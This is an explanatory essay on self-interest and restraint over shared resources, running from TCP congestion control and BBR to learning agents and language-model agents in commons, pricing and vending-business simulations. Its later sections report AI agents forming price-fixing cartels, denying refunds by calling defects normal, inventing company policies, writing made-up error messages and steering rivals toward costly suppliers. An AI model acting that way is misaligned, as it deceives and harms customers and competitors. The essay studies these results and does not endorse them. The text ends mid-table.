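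A user can also gain without breaking the rule by opening several connections. The rule limits each connection rather than each user, so a user with four connections gets about four-fifths of a link shared with a user who has one.

Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002), in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, asked what would happen if every sender adjusted its behaviour to get the most data through. They used analysis and simulation to find the Nash equilibria, which depended on how TCP recovered from losses and how routers dropped packets.

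The selfish equilibria were reasonably efficient when senders used Reno, an older version of TCP, and routers used tail-drop queues. This is probably because Reno recovers poorly from several losses at once and often has to stop and wait for a timer to expire, so a sender that overfills the queue does much of the damage to itself.

With a newer method called selective acknowledgement (SACK), the equilibria were very inefficient under both tail-drop and random early detection (RED), in which a router starts dropping some packets before its queue is full. SACK lets the receiver report exactly which packets are missing, so an aggressive sender can replace them without stalling. Better loss recovery helps every sender, but it also removes a penalty that had limited greed.

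Akella and colleagues found that a simple router rule based on an existing method, CHOKe, could restore efficiency. Under CHOKe, a router with a long queue compares each arriving packet with one picked at random from the queue, and drops both if they come from the same connection. The router does this without keeping a record of who sent what. If a sender fills 80% of the queue, its arriving packets find a match about 80% of the time, so a sender loses more packets as it takes up more of the queue.

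Researchers concluded that the Internet of 2002 was vulnerable to greedy users. It has not collapsed since, which suggests that senders were not playing the selfish equilibrium.

### When Google changed the rule

Packet loss is an imperfect sign of congestion. A router with a small buffer, the memory that holds its queue, may drop packets even when its link is mostly idle (Cardwell 2022, *draft-cardwell-iccrg-bbr-congestion-control*). Senders that slow down after every loss then waste capacity. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, instead estimates the link's capacity and the round-trip time without congestion. Multiplying these gives the amount of data needed in transit to keep the link busy without a queue. BBR's first version largely ignores losses but caps its data in transit at twice that amount.

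Most senders that compete with BBR use CUBIC, which cuts its window to 70% of its size after a loss. Ranysha Ware and colleagues reported in 2019 that a single BBR sender could hold about 40% of a link against as many as 16 loss-based senders, although an equal share among 17 senders would be about 6%. They traced this to BBR's cap on its data in transit. Every ten seconds, BBR cuts that data to four packets so that the queue can empty and BBR can measure the uncongested round-trip time. But CUBIC's packets are still in the queue, so BBR overestimates the round-trip time and sets its cap too high.

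Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022), in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, found that the 2019 model was off by at least 30% in smaller buffers, because it assumed that the queue was always full. Their own model came within 5% for one BBR sender against one CUBIC sender over a wide range of buffer sizes. Solving their equations gives these figures, with the buffer measured in multiples of the data needed to keep the link busy:

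| Buffer size | BBR's share against one CUBIC sender | CUBIC senders at equilibrium, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 13 to 19 |
| 3 | 50% | 17 to 25 |
| 10 | 34% | 23 to 33 |

The last column has a range because the result depends on whether CUBIC senders all cut back together or one at a time.

BBR's advantage shrinks as more senders adopt it because they split a roughly fixed share of the link. With ten senders and a buffer of size 10, the BBR senders together get about 34% of the link, however many there are, if the CUBIC senders all cut back at the same time. A lone BBR sender gets all of that, more than three times an equal share. If five senders use BBR, each gets under 7% and would do better with CUBIC. At the equilibrium mix, neither kind of sender gains by switching.

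Mishra and colleagues tested this with 50 senders, trying every mix of the two algorithms, and the equilibria fell within the predicted range except with very large buffers. When round trips differed, the senders with the shortest ones stayed with CUBIC. They also found that BBR barely shortened the queue until every sender used it, so switching alone does little to reduce a sender's delay. Another algorithm, Copa, got less than an equal share in every mix with CUBIC, so throughput gives senders no reason to adopt it.

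This equilibrium depends on BBR's average share falling below an equal share at some point. If it never does, every sender eventually switches to BBR. *Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance* (Srivastava, Fund and Panwar, 2023) raises that possibility for part of the network. In Taht's mailing-list thread on the Mishra paper (2022), Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's developers, pointed out that the paper's analysis covers long transfers in a steady state, not short ones such as web pages.

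### Later versions of BBR

Google revised BBR to respond more to packet loss, with mixed results. *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025) compares three versions against CUBIC on a wireless link. The first version often exceeded 7.5 megabits per second while CUBIC stayed below 5. The second often yielded bandwidth to CUBIC and sometimes fell below 2. Many losses on Wi-Fi are not caused by congestion, so this version slowed down when it didn't need to. But in the wired tests by Mishra and colleagues, a few senders using the second version took more than an equal share.

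With the third version, BBRv3, one algorithm would rise towards 7.5 megabits per second while the other fell to 2 or 3, and then they would swap. Similar averages over a long test could therefore hide long spells in which one user has a poor connection. Shrestha, Kua and Pokhrel (2025), in *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks*, found that BBRv3 and CUBIC shared a link much more fairly when the router managed its queue actively. The best results came from FQ-CoDel, which gives connections separate queues and drops packets when a queue's delay stays too high.

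Counts of BBR's use mostly predate BBRv3. APNIC's *The game theory behind running CUBIC and BBR on the Internet* (2021) reports that 22% of the 20,000 most popular websites used BBR, while slides by Mishra and colleagues give 18%. An estimate from late 2019 put BBR's share of the data users download at more than 40%. These figures show that BBR spread quickly, but not the current mix of algorithms on the Internet.

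### Why most senders still hold back

The rule has survived partly because of how it works. Slow start and the better timer benefit the sender that uses them, and a sender that halves its window gets a fair share when others do the same, even if it knows nothing about them. But halving doesn't protect a sender from a greedier one, so the rule's survival must also depend on the conditions in which it is used.

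Default software is probably the main reason computers follow a congestion rule. Jacobson and Karels put their algorithms into Berkeley Unix, and later operating systems came with similar ones. Few people know that their computer has a congestion rule, let alone how to change it. For a download, though, the sender is the website, whose engineers can choose the algorithm and measure the results. Dropbox, YouTube and Spotify all cited better throughput when they adopted BBR. Restraint has been weakest among website operators, who are best placed to profit from dropping it.

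A greedy sender also often gains little. A web page may finish loading before the senders have settled into shares of the link, and many transfers are limited by the speed the customer pays for or by how much the application has to send. A video service gains little from sending much faster than people watch.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published specifications for Reno and CUBIC, which gave programmers a safe choice and a shared idea of acceptable behaviour. But the IETF cannot force anyone to comply. In March 2022 the specification for BBR was still a draft, more than two years after BBR was estimated to account for over 40% of downloaded data.

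### Letting routers do the work

Some researchers think the network should not depend on senders' restraint at all. In *Making Greed Work in Networks*, Shenker assumes that users are selfish and that administrators control only the switches that forward their data. How users end up behaving then depends heavily on how the switches decide whose packets to send next.

The best-known proposal is fair queueing, in which a router keeps a separate queue for each connection and serves the queues in turn. Suppose a link can carry 10 packets per round trip, and a cautious sender offers 5 while a greedy one offers 15. With a single queue and tail-drop, the greedy sender gets about 7.5 through and the cautious one 2.5. With fair queueing, each gets 5, and the greedy sender gains nothing by sending its other 10 packets, which wait in its own queue or get dropped. The router has changed the payoffs, so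 the senders' objectives no longer need to include restraint towards each other.

*The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control* considers whether senders could safely ignore fairness and pursue only their own throughput where routers enforce fair shares. The fairness built into TCP is redundant in that case, because routers can drop excess traffic. Jacobson had already argued in 1988 that senders can keep within the network's capacity but cannot ensure that they share it fairly, since only routers handle all the traffic that meets at a link. He expected a well-designed router to drop most of a misbehaving sender's packets.

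I find this view of fairness more convincing, since BBR's spread shows how quickly use of a voluntary rule can decline when a few large senders benefit from changing it. But fair queueing requires routers to do more work, and giving each connection its own queue still rewards a user who opens many connections. Fair queueing also can't recover the capacity that packets use on earlier links before a later router drops them. Senders therefore still need to slow down when their packets aren't getting through, even if every router divides its own link fairly.

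## Tests with learning agents and language models on shared resources

In some tests, researchers give artificial agents only an objective and let them work out how much to take, whereas engineers wrote the rule that makes Internet senders slow down. Agents that pursue only their own harvest tend to deplete the resource. A modest concern for the resource or for other agents often prevents this, at least when every agent has that concern. Language models also overuse shared resources, though not necessarily out of greed. Most of these tests give all the agents the same objective, so they show less about how a restrained agent fares among greedy ones.

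### Learners that pursue only their own harvest

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favour actions that bring more reward. In 2017, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues trained such agents in a simple video game about collecting apples, described in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Apples grew back faster where more uncollected apples were nearby, and an area stripped bare stayed bare until the game restarted. Each agent earned reward only for the apples it collected itself. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps, with no direct reward or penalty for either agent.

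An agent with the apples to itself learned to harvest them sustainably, but groups did not. For roughly the first 900 games, the agents were clumsy and the apples stayed plentiful. As the agents got better at harvesting, they began stripping the whole map about halfway through each game. At the low point, they gathered less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. Since a lone agent could learn to harvest sustainably, the groups probably failed because they shared the apples.

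Harvests recovered after about 1,500 games because the agents learned to knock each other out of the game with a beam, not because they became more restrained. This left fewer agents harvesting at any one time, and the total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned to behave much less sustainably.

In another version, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It drove the others out of one part of the map, harvested that part sustainably and collected more apples than they did. The other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map. The armed agent was not rewarded for conserving apples or for helping the others. It benefited from leaving apples to regrow because it would collect them later, whereas each agent in Levhari and Mirman's fishery loses part of what it spares to its rival.

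### Rewarding agents for the state of the stock

A designer who can't give each agent its own territory can change the reward instead. Von der Osten, Kirley and Miller (2017), in *Sustainability is possible despite greed*, built on Sethi and Somanathan's model of a shared resource, but replaced its fixed types of user with agents that learn. An agent's reward in each round is

u × (profit signal) + (1 − u) × (stock signal)

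where u is the weight on profit. The profit signal is 1 if the agent made a profit, 0 if it broke even and −1 if it made a loss. The stock signal is 1 if the stock rose, 0 if it stayed the same and −1 if it fell.

With equal weights, small groups learned to keep the stock near the level the researchers had calculated to be best, and their savings grew. Larger groups, of up to 15 agents, had trouble staying profitable. The researchers think this is because each agent's effort had too little effect on the result for the agent to learn from it. In groups of ten, the stock could survive even when profit had most of the weight, but agents that pursued only profit depleted it.

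The title makes the result sound more favourable to greed than it is. The profit signal records only whether an agent made money, so a tiny profit earns the same reward as a huge one. Even with all its weight on profit, such an agent is closer to a satisficer with a very low target than to a greedy agent. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much weight on the stock would restrain agents that try to maximise profit.

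The profit signal also explains why the cost of harvesting mattered so much. When effort was cheap, agents overharvested unless the stock had a large weight in their reward. With the parameters listed for the experiments, agents harvesting at the maximum allowed effort start to lose money when the stock falls below about 70% of its maximum if a unit of effort costs 0.5, but only below about 17% if it costs 0.2. Higher costs therefore give agents an earlier sign that they are taking too much. Very high costs protected the stock but made it almost impossible for the agents to earn a profit.

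Choosing the right weights by hand is difficult, so Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, tried to learn a suitable reward from examples. They recorded pairs of agents harvesting apples on a small grid and scored each recording by how well the pair coped with disruptions. The score combined how much the agents ate, how equally they shared the apples, how many apples remained and how long each agent went without food. An algorithm then looked for a reward that would rank the recordings in the same order as the scores did.

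The researchers compared this learned reward with an ordinary individual reward and a hybrid of the two. The hybrid reduced the number of collapses and kept performance up during disruptions. But the designer still has to decide what goes into the score, and an agent trained this way will ignore any harm the score leaves out.

### When agents care too little about themselves

Agents can also have too little self-interest. In *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers* (2024), Kremer-Herman and Gupta varied selfishness in Sugarscape, a simulated society whose members gather food, trade, reproduce and fight. An agent chooses a move by adding up how happy the move would make everyone affected, weighting its own happiness by s and each other agent's by 1 − s. The researchers ran 100 societies of 250 agents at each of 101 values of s.

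| Weight on self (s) | Societies that died out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.76 to 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.86 to 0.90 | 21% |
| 0.91 to 0.95 | 56% |
| 1 | 62% |

In the harvest game's notation, s corresponds to a weight on others of λ = (1 − s)/s. At s = 0.8, λ is 1/4, so societies nearly always survived if agents gave each neighbour at least a quarter of the weight they gave themselves. The completely selfish societies failed largely because agents killed their neighbours for food, which has no equivalent in the harvest game.

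The completely selfless societies failed because agents gave up their own lives for trivial benefits to others. An agent with s = 0 puts no value on its own survival, whereas an agent with λ = 1 in the harvest game values itself and its rival equally. Raising s from 0 to 0.01 stopped most of the needless sacrifices.

Every agent in a given society had the same s, so the experiments didn't test what happens when selfish agents enter a more generous society. Kremer-Herman and Gupta suggest testing mixed populations next.

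Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, observed similar sacrifices among language models. Five small models used energy whenever they generated text and earned it back by answering questions correctly. A model that ran out of energy shut down until another donated some. When told to maximise the group's total energy, models gave energy to revive others, sometimes shutting themselves down in the process. When told to maximise their own, they rarely sabotaged each other directly but sometimes gave self-serving advice. The experiment shows that a one-sentence objective can change how much a model will give up for others, though it didn't test overharvesting because the models had no common stock to deplete.

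### Language models that share an energy reserve

Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim in 2024 to test whether groups of language models could manage a shared resource, such as a fishery or a pasture. The main result was that models given neutral instructions usually depleted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available (summarised in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues).

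In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at when this happens. Four copies of one model each managed an electricity user with a private battery. Each user had a solar-style surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) during the day and needed 10 kWh at night, which left it 2.75 kWh short. It could draw the difference from a shared reserve, switch off some demand, or fall back on the public grid. The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full, the level at which it regrew fastest.

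Each agent had instructions to keep its own electricity supply going. These included a note that the reserve was finite and that heavy use could reduce its future capacity, but no request to preserve it or to cooperate. Agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had drawn, and didn't know the run would last 24 rounds.

The researchers kept the agents' combined shortfall at 11 kWh and varied how fast the reserve regrew. They measured overuse by how far the reserve was below half of its capacity, averaged over the run. A gap of 0 means it never closed a round below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty. Each figure is an average of ten runs:

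| Most the reserve can regrow per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

In the first two rows, the agents didn't have to hold back, because they could draw everything they needed without depleting the reserve. Once they had to hold back, all three models failed. In the last row, 29 of the 30 runs practically emptied the reserve. On average this first happened in round 20 with GPT, round 17 with Gemini and round 14 with Grok. Depletion was even worse when the researchers raised both the demand and the speed of regrowth, so slow regrowth wasn't the cause.

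If the reserve's capacity stayed intact, the four agents could have kept it half full by using only about 1.8 kWh less per round between them, under 5% of their night-time demand. They did show some restraint, since drawing their full shortfall every night would have emptied the reserve in about ten rounds. In the first half of the run, the GPT groups requested only 4% more than the most the reserve could regrow. But a small excess adds up, because the reserve regrows more slowly the further it falls below half full.

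### Greed, poor calculation or failed coordination

If the models emptied the reserve because their objective counted only their own supply, a designer should change that objective. If they misjudged how fast the reserve would regrow, they need better forecasts or more careful reasoning, and an objective that also counts the others' supply might not help. If each left the saving to the others, they need a way to agree on how much each should save.

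Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues investigated this by calculating what purely self-interested agents would do in the same situation. When such agents valued each round 95% as much as the one before, they preserved the reserve at every rate of regrowth. At 90%, they depleted it about as much as the language models did, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarce settings. The researchers conclude that self-interest alone doesn't explain the overuse and that the models behaved as if they were impatient.

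By a rough calculation, a patient selfish agent has reason to hold back here. It could make the whole saving alone by drawing 1.8 kWh less each night and buying that amount from the grid. If the reserve ran out, it would have to replace 2.75 kWh a night. It would therefore rather make the saving alone than lose the reserve, though it would prefer that another agent did so. The others can't take much of what it leaves, because they can draw no more than their own unmet need, whereas a greedy rival in the harvest game takes half of whatever an agent spares. Failed coordination is therefore a plausible explanation, since four agents might each wait for another to cut back.

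However, the benchmark may understate the harm of self-interest. Its agents choose what fractions to save, contribute and draw, and can't adjust them as the reserve rises or falls. Self-interested agents that could adjust them might overuse the reserve even when they were patient, as they do in Amir and Nannerup's fishery.

Overuse may also have hurt the models less than the researchers' term "self-defeating" suggests. The benchmark penalises a kWh of demand switched off half as much as a kWh bought from the grid, so saving 1.8 kWh a night for 24 rounds would add about 22 to a group's penalty. Grid purchases added an average of 16.8 for the GPT groups, 28.4 for the Grok groups and 39.7 for the Gemini groups, on top of the penalty for any demand they had switched off. The GPT groups may therefore have lost little by the end of the run. Most of the harm from an empty reserve would have come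 after the experiment ended.

Only Gemini improved when the researchers set the models to reason at greater length. Its average gap in the scarcest setting fell from 0.455 to 0.102, so poor calculation probably accounted for a large part of the original gap. GPT's gap rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, changes small enough to be chance. Extra reasoning may also help a model find ways to benefit from others' restraint. In a 2025 paper on public goods games, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported that reasoning models "become free-riders".

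Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of limited planning, a poor understanding of regrowth and failed coordination. They could learn more by letting one model manage all four electricity users, much as Perolat and colleagues let one agent harvest the apples alone. If that model also emptied the reserve, limited planning or a poor understanding of regrowth would be enough to explain the result. If it preserved the reserve, they could test whether four separate models did better when they could talk.

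### Mixing restrained and greedy agents

AI agents already compete for some shared resources. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions programs that collected training data from small code-hosting websites so aggressively that they took some of the sites down. To study larger groups than earlier tests had, the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for playing games against many others.

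Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a short program. Half of the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy that put the group first, and half for a "Selfish" one that put the agent first. Willis and colleagues collected 512 programs of each kind from each model for each game. They then formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 players from different mixtures of one model's programs. The programs had access to the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round, but not to their identities.

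The game closest to a fishery lasts 20 rounds, and in each round every player takes either a small harvest or one twice as large. The stock grows back completely if everyone takes the small harvest, but is gone after one round if everyone takes the large one. The researchers scored each group's total payoff from 0% (the worst possible result) to 100% (the best).

With Claude's or GPT's programs, all-Collective groups did well at every size. Payoffs fell as the share of Selfish programs grew, and groups with a Selfish majority did worse the larger they were. Gemini's programs did well in groups of four whatever the mixture. But in groups of 64, even an all-Collective group scored just 50%, so Selfish instructions can't explain that result. In a sample of the code for this game, the researchers noticed that programs responded mostly to how much stock was left and less to what the other players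 did.

The other two games show that the right amount of restraint depends on the game. In a public goods game, Claude's and GPT's groups did much worse once the Collective share fell to around 40%. Gemini's groups did well even when all the programs were Selfish, because its Selfish programs often contributed anyway. In the third game, the group avoids a disaster if at least half of its members contribute. Further contributions lower the contributor's payoff without helping anyone, and groups with many Collective programs contributed too much.

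### Whether greedy agents quickly out-extract restrained ones

Reid and colleagues think voluntary restraint won't protect a shared resource. They write that an organisation whose agents respect the resource is "quickly out-extracted by counterparties that do not". They cite no experiment for this, but reason that when agents interact repeatedly, strategies that extract more value get better results and so become more common. They therefore recommend limits that every participant must follow, such as quotas, prices and automatic cut-offs when total use gets too high.

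The fishery-like game makes it possible to check part of this argument by calculation. Suppose that four agents play for 20 rounds, and that each either always takes the small harvest or always takes the large one. By the game's rules, they earn:

| Greedy agents in the group | Each restrained agent earns | Each greedy agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | – |
| 1 | 23.1 | 46.1 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 12.5 |
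| 3 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 4 | – | 4 |

Greedy agents always earn twice as much as restrained ones in the same group, starting from the first round. But if one agent is already greedy, a restrained agent that also becomes greedy cuts its own earnings from 23.1 to 12.5. An owner who compares its agent's earnings with the greedy rival's will be tempted to switch, even though switching will leave the owner with less.

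In a larger group of 64, however, the first greedy agent earns about 79 instead of 40, and the others lose only about 0.6 each. Each agent bears so little of the damage it causes that greed is profitable in absolute as well as relative terms, at least while most of the others hold back.

Willis and colleagues also simulated how such choices might spread. In their simulation, 512 users each pick a model and an attitude, play in randomly formed groups, and tend to copy users who earned more. These were the averages at the end of 2,000 rounds of copying:

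| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Group payoff, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Group payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, Selfish users took over in all three games and payoffs were poor, which supports Reid and colleagues. In groups of four, more than half of the users in the shared-stock game remained Collective, and the groups earned nearly as much as possible. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of Collective users by chance, and that these groups do so well that others copy them.

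The simulation does not support the word "quickly". The researchers studied where the population would settle, and say they do not predict how long a real one would take to get there. They also assume that users can see how well others are doing and will readily copy them. Real users may find it hard to change, or may stay with a familiar product, as most do with their computer's congestion rule.

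The evidence therefore supports enforced limits more strongly for large, anonymous groups than for small ones. In a small group, an organisation that restrains its agents will probably earn less than a greedy rival, but it may still earn more than if it overused the resource too.

### How far the results depend on wording and simple rules

A weight in a formula sets an agent's restraint more precisely than instructions to a language model do. Willis and colleagues used four words for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for Collective, and "opportunistic" and "self-interested" for Selfish. Programs written for words in the same set were generally similar. The exception was "collective", which in the shared-stock game led to programs that did not clearly resemble those for the other words in its set.

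The same instructions also produced different behaviour in different models. The researchers ran the shared-stock programs against every possible history of a seven-round game with four players. GPT's Collective programs chose the small harvest 67% of the time, Claude's 51% and Gemini's 33%. These figures understate the programs' restraint, because three-quarters of the histories lead to a choice in the final round, when nobody will need the stock again and a large harvest does the group no harm.

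The energy experiment used a single set of instructions, so it can't show whether an explicit request to preserve the reserve would have prevented the overuse. Reid and colleagues recommend including such goals, because an agent may otherwise overlook sustainability. They add that an agent with an explicit goal may still not balance it against its other tasks as its owner intended. Both studies also mostly used smaller, cheaper models set to reason only briefly, and more capable models may behave differently.

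Neither study let agents talk, identify individual rivals or punish them. In the human experiments that Falk and colleagues analysed, groups that could talk did far better than groups that couldn't. Language models can negotiate too, so their results in silent, anonymous games may not predict well how they would manage a resource when they can make agreements.

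## When restraint harms outsiders: sellers who hold back

Talking to each other helps people look after a shared resource. It also helps sellers earn more, but at their customers' expense. Most countries forbid sellers to agree on prices. Markets provide the strongest case for greed because sellers who restrain themselves together, as fishers do to save a fishery, form a cartel.

### The harvest game with buyers

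Suppose the two agents are sellers with no costs, and buyers will take X units at a price of 12 − X. The value buyers place on a unit ranges from nearly 12 down to nothing. A buyer who values a unit at 10 and pays 4 gains 6. The sum of these gains is called the buyers' surplus, which here equals X²/2.

Two greedy sellers together bring 8 units to market and charge 4 per unit. They earn a profit of 32, and buyers gain a surplus of 32. If the sellers hold back to the 6 units that maximise their joint profit, the price rises to 6 and their profit rises to 36, but the buyers' surplus falls to 18.

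Buyers therefore lose 14 while sellers gain 4. Buyers pay 2 more for each of the 6 units they still buy, which transfers 12 to sellers. The other 2 units go unsold, so buyers lose another 2 and sellers lose the 8 they used to earn on those units, a combined loss of 10 that nobody receives.

| Behaviour of the two sellers | Units sold | Price | Profits | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
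| Both restrained | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| One restrained at 3, one greedy | 7.5 | 4.5 | 33.75 | 28.1 | 61.9 |
| Both greedy | 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Both spiteful (λ = −1/3) | 9 | 3 | 27 | 40.5 | 67.5 |
| Both copying the higher earner | 12 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

Buyers rank these outcomes in the opposite order from sellers. They gain the most from spite and imitation, which look disastrous for the sellers that practise them. When one seller holds back alone, buyers lose almost 3.9, the seller also loses, and only its rival gains.

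An extra unit adds its price to the total surplus, because it is worth that much to the next buyer and costs nothing to make. Even greedy sellers produce too little, since each counts the lower price on its own units as a loss, although buyers gain that amount. The total gets closer to its maximum as the number of sellers grows, and with ten greedy sellers it is 71.4 out of 72. Ten greedy fishers, by contrast, waste two-thirds of what their fishery could yield.

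### Who gets what the other takers lose

When one agent takes an extra unit, every unit the others hold loses 1 in value, whether the agents are fishers or sellers. The cases differ in who receives what the others lose. Fishers must spend longer at sea for the same catch, and nobody gains from the wasted time and fuel. Sellers lose because the price falls, and their customers gain the difference. If two agents go from 3 units each to 4, they are 4 worse off in either case, but when they are sellers, buyers gain 14.

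In many real cases, restraint has both good and bad effects. If fishers supply the only market on an island, their restraint protects the stock but also raises the price of fish. The price would not rise if they sold into a world market, where their catch is too small to affect it. Selling can also hurt people who buy nothing. If each unit sold did 6 worth of damage through pollution, the best total would be 6 units, and a cartel would sell that amount without trying to limit pollution. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1974 that the monopolist is the conservationist's friend.

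Greed can waste resources even in an ordinary market if firms pay to enter it. With an entry cost of 1, the harvest game attracts eleven greedy sellers, and the total surplus after entry costs is 60.5. Four sellers would have produced about 65.1, because later entrants mostly take customers from existing firms while each adds another entry cost. But eleven greedy sellers still produce a larger surplus than a cartel of two, which leaves 52.

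A designer who gives a seller some concern for others must therefore decide which others to include. Two sellers that put a weight of λ on each other's profit sell 12/(3 + λ) units each. If they put the same weight on the buyers' surplus as well, they sell

12/(3 − λ)

units each. At λ = 0.5, that is 4.8 instead of 3.43. At λ = 1, sellers that care only about each other form a cartel, while sellers that also care about buyers sell 6 each and give the goods away. The second objective only makes sense for a real firm if it also counts the firm's costs, but it shows that concern for others can mean selling more as well as less.

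### Pricing programs that learned to hold back

The case for greed depends on greedy sellers competing, but sellers that meet repeatedly can earn more if they all hold back and retaliate against anyone who cuts prices. Software can learn to do this even if nobody tells it to.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in 2020. They had two Q-learning programs set prices for competing products, choosing from 15 prices. Each program's reward was its own profit. Its input was the prices both had charged in the previous period, and it could not send messages. Each unit cost 1 to make. In a single round, two sellers each choosing the most profitable response to the other's price would charge about 1.47, while one owner of both products would charge about 1.92.

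The programs typically gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a full cartel would have brought. By the demand formula, that means prices of about 1.70 to 1.80 if both charge the same. The programs also learned to punish price cuts temporarily. When the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its own, and over the next several periods both returned to high prices. With three sellers, the share of the extra cartel profit they gained fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

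Learning took about 850,000 periods on average in the main example. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,000 years, though a firm could train its program in a simulation first. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on controlling collusion between language models, summarises this research and adds that the stability of high prices depends on timing and on what sellers can observe. It also notes that automatic repricing is already widespread on large platforms such as Amazon Marketplace.

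### Language models that set prices

Language models already have general knowledge of business, so they don't need to learn it in the market by trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put pairs of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into a market like Calvano's. The two benchmark prices were the same apart from a change of currency units. In each of 300 periods, an agent read its instructions, the recent prices and profits, and its own earlier notes, then set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the other seller.

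The pairs settled on prices above the competitive level within those 300 periods, but how far above depended on seemingly harmless wording in their instructions. Prices were higher with instructions to avoid actions that would undermine profitability than with a reminder that a seller who undercuts its competitor usually sells more. The researchers found that the agents' aim of avoiding price wars contributed to the high prices.

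Some odd behaviour in such experiments is simply malfunction. In slides for a 2025 talk, Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski showed early GPT-4 agents failing to follow the instructions for setting a price and writing a made-up error message in their notes.

A high price also doesn't prove that sellers are punishing each other for price cuts. They may not have tried low prices often enough to learn that low prices are profitable. Fortune (2025) reports on a working paper from the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which trading programs colluded in simulated financial markets, and describes the programs as both smart and stupid enough to do so. Buyers pay the same price whether it results from punishment or from too little experimentation, but the cause matters to a regulator because competition law mainly targets agreements, and two programs may reach high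 prices without making one.

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing a market. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment by Ryan Lin and colleagues in which language-model firms sold several products and each came to specialise, without communicating directly. The harvest game shows why this pays if there are two products, each with its own price of 12 − X. If both sellers compete in both markets, each earns 32. If each keeps to one product, it sells 6 units and earns 36. Each seller makes its most profitable choice in the market it serves and holds back only by staying out of the other's, so an inspector who looked at one product at a time would see no restraint.

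When agents can talk, they may openly agree to keep prices high. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction in which models had the sole goal of maximising their total profit and could use a chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels. One seller proposed that everyone ask for 63, the highest price the market would bear, and that nobody undercut.

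### A profit goal and little else

In these pricing experiments, agents could do little except choose a price or quantity. A business simulation gives them more ways to make money, including cheating their suppliers and customers.

The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes work by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School with Andon Labs, an AI safety company. They asked 20 commercial AI models to run a simulated vending machine for a year and maximise profit. The models started with $500, found suppliers, bargained over wholesale prices, set retail prices and dealt with complaints. In some runs a model worked alone, and in others four competed and could email each other. The instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

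Some models denied refunds by calling defects normal variation, or invented company policies to avoid returns. Others fixed prices. Three agents formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up after one agent found another selling below the agreed price, which customers would have welcomed, and called it a "declaration of war".

Soltes says the misconduct was deliberate, and the agents' reasoning logs lend some support to this. The simulation charged agents for the text they generated, so thinking cost money. Some agents stopped weighing refund requests and dismissed most of them, often without looking at them. A pure profit objective penalises both the refund and the effort of deciding whether a customer's complaint is fair.

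These results combine honest dealing with holding back output, and a designer needs to keep the two apart. Honest dealing means telling suppliers the truth, paying refunds that are due and keeping lawful promises. Holding back output means that sellers sell less, or charge more, than they would under competition. An honest seller can compete as hard as it likes, and a cartel member can keep every promise to its partners. Customers are better off if agents deal honestly and don't hold back output.

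### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs runs its own version of this test, which allows comparison of models over several months. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs tells each model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after a year. Some simulated suppliers try to exploit the model, and customers can demand refunds at any time. In a separate test, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can trade and cooperate, but each has its own score.

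Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, given this instruction early in 2026, organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also reportedly steered competitors toward expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that were running out of stock.

Later models behaved differently from one another. The balances below come from the single-seller test, while the cartels come from tests with several sellers:

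| Model | Average balance, single seller | Price agreements with rivals | Dealings with suppliers and customers |
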